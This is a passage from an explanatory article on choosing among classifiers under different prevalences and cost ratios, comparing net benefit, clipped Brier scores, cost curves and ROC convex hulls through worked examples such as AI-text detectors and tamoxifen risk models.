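Desklib has the lowest AUC of the four but the second-highest two-way score. A university that has to keep false accusations rare would have reason to prefer it to Fakespot and Binoculars. But the minimum TPR also discards information. On tweets, every detector except Pangram scored zero, so the measure can't show which of the other eight came closest to being usable. Model A would also score zero under these limits because its TPR is only 0.225 at an FPR of 5%, while Model B would score 18.

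Thorat and Caines also compared detectors trained to maximise the two-way score with detectors trained in the standard way. On new texts from their own collection, the standard detectors did slightly better. On student essays from other datasets, the best standard detector's lowest FPR was 91%, with a TPR of 86%, which is worse than flagging at random. The best detector trained on the two-way score had an FPR of 0.7% and a TPR of 84%. The human and AI essays came from different datasets, which may account for part of this gap. Gao's attempts to retrain a monitor for low FPRs had mixed results, so training for the target range is worth trying but needs a separate test.

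### Decision curves and net benefit

Doctors often think in terms of the risk at which they would act, so medical researchers compare models over a range of risk thresholds. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, plots a quantity called net benefit at each threshold. For *n* cases and a cost ratio *r*,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{TP}}{n} - \frac{1}{r}\cdot\frac{\text{FP}}{n}$$

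The formula converts false positives into an equivalent number of true positives and subtracts them from the true positives. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive, 20 false positives cancel out one true positive. The horizontal axis shows the risk threshold 1/(1 + *r*), which is 4.8% for *r* = 20 and 0.5% for *r* = 200. At 1% prevalence, the net benefits are as follows.

| Policy | Cost ratio 20 | Cost ratio 200 |
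|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everything | −0.0395 | 0.0051 |
| Run A at (0.20, 0.90) | −0.0009 | 0.0080 |
| Run B at (0.01, 0.60) | 0.0055 | 0.0060 |

A net benefit of 0.0055 means that using B on 10,000 cases is worth as much as finding 55 positives with no false alarms. The maximum possible net benefit is 0.01, the prevalence.

Net benefit equals the prevalence minus 1/*r* times the expected cost per case, so at any one cost ratio it ranks models in the same order as expected cost. The decision curve adds a convenient unit, a view of the whole range of cost ratios, and a built-in comparison with flagging nothing and flagging everything.

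A standard decision curve also depends on calibration, because it applies each risk threshold to the model's predicted probabilities. A calibrated version of A would give the cases in its upper band a risk of 4.3%. At a threshold of 4.8%, it would flag nobody and its net benefit would be zero. If A overstated that risk as 10%, it would flag the whole band and its net benefit would fall to −0.0009. The standard curve is therefore useful for a hospital that will act on the unadjusted probabilities. A team that sets its threshold from a measured ROC curve should calculate net benefit at that threshold instead.

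If one model's curve is higher throughout the plausible range, that model is the better choice. If the curves cross within the range, the plot shows where each model is better but not which is better overall. Flores and colleagues argue against choosing by average height, because the average has no clear meaning when patients value treatment differently. Net benefit gives every true positive the same value, although a patient who dreads the side effects gains less from treatment than one who doesn't.

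### The clipped Brier score

Flores and colleagues propose a clipped Brier score for this situation. It averages the loss only over risk thresholds from *a* to *b*, whereas the ordinary Brier score averages it over all cost shares.

The derivation follows the one for the ordinary score, but adds up the costs only within the range. At a risk threshold of *t*, a miss costs 1 − *t* and a false alarm costs *t*. For a positive and a negative with a predicted probability *p* inside the range, the totals are

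$$\int_p^b (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-p)^2-(1-b)^2}{2}, \qquad \int_a^p t\,dt = \frac{p^2-a^2}{2}$$

These are squared errors with a constant subtracted. To calculate the score, one moves every prediction below *a* up to *a* and every prediction above *b* down to *b*, and takes the ordinary Brier score of the result. One then subtracts the score that perfect predictions would get after the same clipping, and divides by *b* − *a*. The result is twice the average loss over the range. (The main theorem in the paper leaves out this factor of 2, although the proof includes it. Rankings are the same either way.)

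For calibrated versions of A and B at 1% prevalence, the range decides which model wins.

| Risk thresholds | Cost ratios | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100% (ordinary Brier score) | all | 0.0096 | 0.0077 | B |
| 2% to 9% | 49 to 10 | 0.0173 | 0.0086 | B |
| 0.2% to 1% | 499 to 99 | 0.0044 | 0.0075 | A |

Both teams would select B using the ordinary Brier score, but the team that considers a miss at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm would select A using the clipped score.

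The clipped score is also a reply to Assel and colleagues, who argued in 2017 that the Brier score is unsuitable for medicine because it averages over thresholds that no clinician would use. When Flores and colleagues reproduced the simulation described earlier, they added the clipped score for thresholds from 5% to 20%. The table shows five of the eight options. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Option | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Brier score | Clipped Brier score |
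|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sensitive test | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Well-calibrated model | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Assume everyone is ill | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Very specific test | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Assume everyone is healthy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The very specific test has the better ordinary Brier score, while the very sensitive test has the better clipped score and the higher net benefit at 5%. The reply therefore accepts the criticism of the full range but keeps the method. The clipped score and net benefit can still produce different rankings. Assuming that everyone is ill has a higher net benefit at 5% than the very specific test, but a worse clipped score, because it is useless at a threshold of 20%. A clinic that is certain it will act at 5% should use net benefit at that threshold instead of averaging.

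The paper's real example is tamoxifen, a drug doctors offer to women at high risk of breast cancer. Recommended risk thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues compared two logistic regressions with two XGBoost models, one of which they modified to focus on a threshold of 2%. The modified model had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, and its AUC of 0.591 was below the better logistic regression's 0.606. Within the range of recommended thresholds, its clipped Brier score was about 18% lower than any other model's. The table of scores has no confidence intervals, so that lead may not be reliable. Still, the example shows that a model can look bad on both standard metrics because of predictions that don't affect any treatment decision.

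A clipped score treats all predictions above the range as equal. With an upper limit of 3%, predicted risks of 4% and 90% get the same score. That is harmless for a yes-or-no choice about tamoxifen, but a hospital that also used the probabilities to decide who needs an urgent scan would want a score that distinguishes the two.

How a team weights the cost ratios within its range can matter as much as the range's limits. Suppose a team's cost ratio could be anywhere from 24 to 499, which corresponds to risk thresholds from 4% down to 0.2%. If all thresholds in the range are equally likely, B has the lower average loss, with a clipped Brier score of 0.0081 against 0.0103 for A. Flores and colleagues also derive a clipped log loss, which treats all values of the logarithm of the cost ratio as equally likely. By that measure, A has the lower average loss, 0.0035 against 0.0038 for B. When the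 range includes the break-even ratio of 62.7, the team has to say which part of the range is more likely.

### Cost curves

A plot can show where the choice changes without averaging anything. In the cost curves of Drummond and Holte, the horizontal axis is skew, the combination of prevalence and costs introduced earlier. In terms of the cost ratio, it is

$$x = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)}$$

The vertical axis shows expected cost as a fraction of what it would be if the classifier got every case wrong. Each point on a ROC curve becomes a straight line on this plot. The line starts at the FPR on the left edge, where only false alarms matter, and ends at the miss rate on the right edge, where only misses matter:

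$$y = \text{FPR}\,(1-x) + (1-\text{TPR})\,x$$

Model A's corner becomes a line from 0.20 down to 0.10, and B's becomes a line from 0.01 up to 0.40. Flagging nothing gives the diagonal that rises from 0 to 1, and flagging everything gives the one that falls from 1 to 0. A model with many thresholds has one line for each, and the lowest line at each *x* gives the model's lowest achievable cost. These lowest points form the lower envelope, which contains the same information as the convex hull of the ROC curve.

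| Cost ratio at 1% prevalence | *x* | Lowest cost, A | Lowest cost, B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.168 | 0.076 | B lower by 0.093 |
| 62.7 | 0.39 | 0.161 | 0.161 | Tie |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.133 | 0.271 | A lower by 0.138 |

The envelopes of A and B cross at *x* = 0.39, and the better choice changes at that point. The point where their ROC curves cross does not mark this change.

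The vertical gap between two cost curves shows how much a wrong choice would add to the expected cost. Drummond and Holte plot four versions of a decision tree learner on the sonar data, each with a different splitting rule. The ROC curves are close together and tangled. One version is visibly the best, but a reader can't tell by how much. The cost curves are clearly separated, and they show that the best version is hardly better than the second-best for *x* between 0.3 and 0.6, so a team operating in that range could pick either.

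Cost curves also make it easier to combine repeated training runs. Researchers often average ROC curves by taking the mean TPR at each FPR, but the averaged curve doesn't give the runs' average cost. Drummond and Holte illustrate this with two runs whose curves have corners at (0.04, 0.40) and (0.30, 0.80). Under the operating condition where both corners have the same cost, a point at an FPR of 0.17 needs a TPR of 0.60 to match that cost. The averaged ROC curve has a TPR of only 0.47 there, which makes the method look worse than either run. Averaging the heights of the cost curves gives the correct expected cost at every *x*.

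The plot shows only relative costs, so a team still needs the actual cost of an error to calculate its savings. It is also poorly suited to a fixed review capacity, because the matching point lies beyond the plot's left edge, possibly far beyond it. Drummond and Holte recommend a ROC plot in that case.

### Keeping several models

If operating conditions will change, the team can keep several models and choose among them later. Provost and Fawcett draw the convex hull over the ROC curves of all the models and keep those that reach it. They prove that under any combination of prevalence and costs, some corner of this hull has the lowest expected cost. A model that doesn't reach the hull can't have the lowest expected cost under any condition.

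For A and B, the joint hull runs from (0, 0) through B's corner and A's corner to (1, 1). At 1% prevalence, the team should therefore keep both models and switch from B to A when the cost ratio rises above 62.7. At 5% prevalence, the switch comes at a ratio of 12. A fraud team could estimate prevalence each month from a sample of recent payments and change models when the estimate crosses the switching point for its cost ratio.

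The joint hull has an area of 0.906, more than the AUC of either model. Under an FPR ceiling or a fixed review capacity, a mixture of the two models can also find more positives than either model alone. With a ceiling of 10%, sending a random 47% of cases to A and the rest to B catches 74% of the positives, compared with 64% for B alone. With 100,000 reviews per 1,000,000 cases, the best mixture finds about 7,320 positives, compared with 6,342 for B and 4,348 for A. As with mixing two thresholds, the team has to accept that chance will determine how it treats some people.

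A new model is worth keeping only if it extends the hull. Suppose a third model has its corner at (0.08, 0.75). Its AUC is 0.835, lower than A's, so a team that ranked models by AUC would probably discard it. However, its corner lies above the line between B and A, and at 1% prevalence it has the lowest cost of the three for cost ratios from 46 to 79. At a ratio of 62.7, it would reduce the cost from 260,700 to about 236,000. The team would still have to decide whether a saving of 9% in a narrow range justifies maintaining a third model.

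Provost and Fawcett suggest that if a team can't specify its operating conditions even when the system is running, it can use feedback to adjust the system. The team moves left along the hull if there are too many false alarms and right if the system flags too few cases. But staff see every false alarm they investigate, while a missed fraud may surface months later and a missed tumour may take years to appear. This feedback would therefore tend to push the system towards too few alarms unless someone regularly checks a sample of the cases it didn't flag.

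The method also assumes that the measured TPRs and FPRs are accurate, as Provost and Fawcett acknowledge. A hull over many models is too optimistic, as is the best of many measured scores, because both favor models that did well partly by chance. If the mix of cases within a class changes, every model on the hull needs testing again because their TPRs and FPRs may have changed.

### Choosing one model when nobody knows the condition

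Sometimes a team can deploy only one model and can't narrow down how people will use it, as when a company sells a classifier to hundreds of hospitals. AUC is then a defensible default. It is also defensible for researchers who are comparing methods rather than choosing a model for a particular deployment, a distinction McDermott and colleagues draw. Flores and colleagues consider AUC suitable when each deployment has a fixed quota of positive decisions and the size of the quota varies between deployments, although AUC gives implausibly large quotas full weight.

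A metric with a stated cost weighting, such as the H-measure or the area under the cost curve, is easier to defend when each decision is made independently, because readers can see the weights and disagree with them. Drummond and Holte note that a rough probability distribution over the horizontal axis of a cost curve is enough to calculate each model's expected cost. Most teams know at least that a miss is worse than a false alarm, and using that knowledge improves the weighting.

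The cost curve also shows how much more each model can cost than the other. A's cost exceeds B's by at most 0.10 on the vertical axis, at a cost ratio of 22 when prevalence is 1%. B's cost exceeds A's by at most 0.16, at a ratio of 245 for the same prevalence. A seller who doesn't know its customers' costs and wants to limit the largest possible loss could reasonably choose A. A also has the higher AUC, but the two criteria can disagree for other pairs of models.

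### A selection procedure

1. Before anyone sees the results, write down the expected prevalence, the cost ratio and any limits, with a range for each figure that is uncertain. The people who will bear the costs should help to set them.
2. Collect test cases that resemble those in the deployment. Set thresholds on one part and compare the models on another.
3. Add flagging nothing, flagging everything and the current system to the comparison.
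4. Pick the method from the table below that matches what the team knows.
5. Calculate an interval for the difference between the two best models on the same cases. If it includes zero, collect more cases or choose the model that is simpler to run.
6. Fix the threshold, measure the chosen model once on fresh cases, and repeat the comparison when prevalence, costs or capacity change.

| What the team knows | What to compare | Main weakness |
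|---|---|---|
| Prevalence and cost ratio | Total cost or net benefit | A wrong cost ratio can reverse the choice |
| FPR ceiling | TPR at the ceiling | A strict ceiling needs many negatives, and false alarms below it count for nothing |
| Review capacity | Positives on a full list | The best model can change when the number of cases does |
| Range of FPRs | Partial AUC over that range | The limits can decide the result, and models with equal costs may run at different FPRs |
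| Range of cost ratios, with calibrated probabilities | Decision curves, then the clipped Brier score if they cross | The score depends on the weights inside the range |
| Range of cost ratios, with scores only | Cost curves | The lowest measured costs are too optimistic without fresh data |
| Conditions that will change | Joint hull of several models | The team must maintain several models and notice when to switch |
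| Almost nothing | AUC or a stated cost weighting | Either can pick the wrong model for a particular user |
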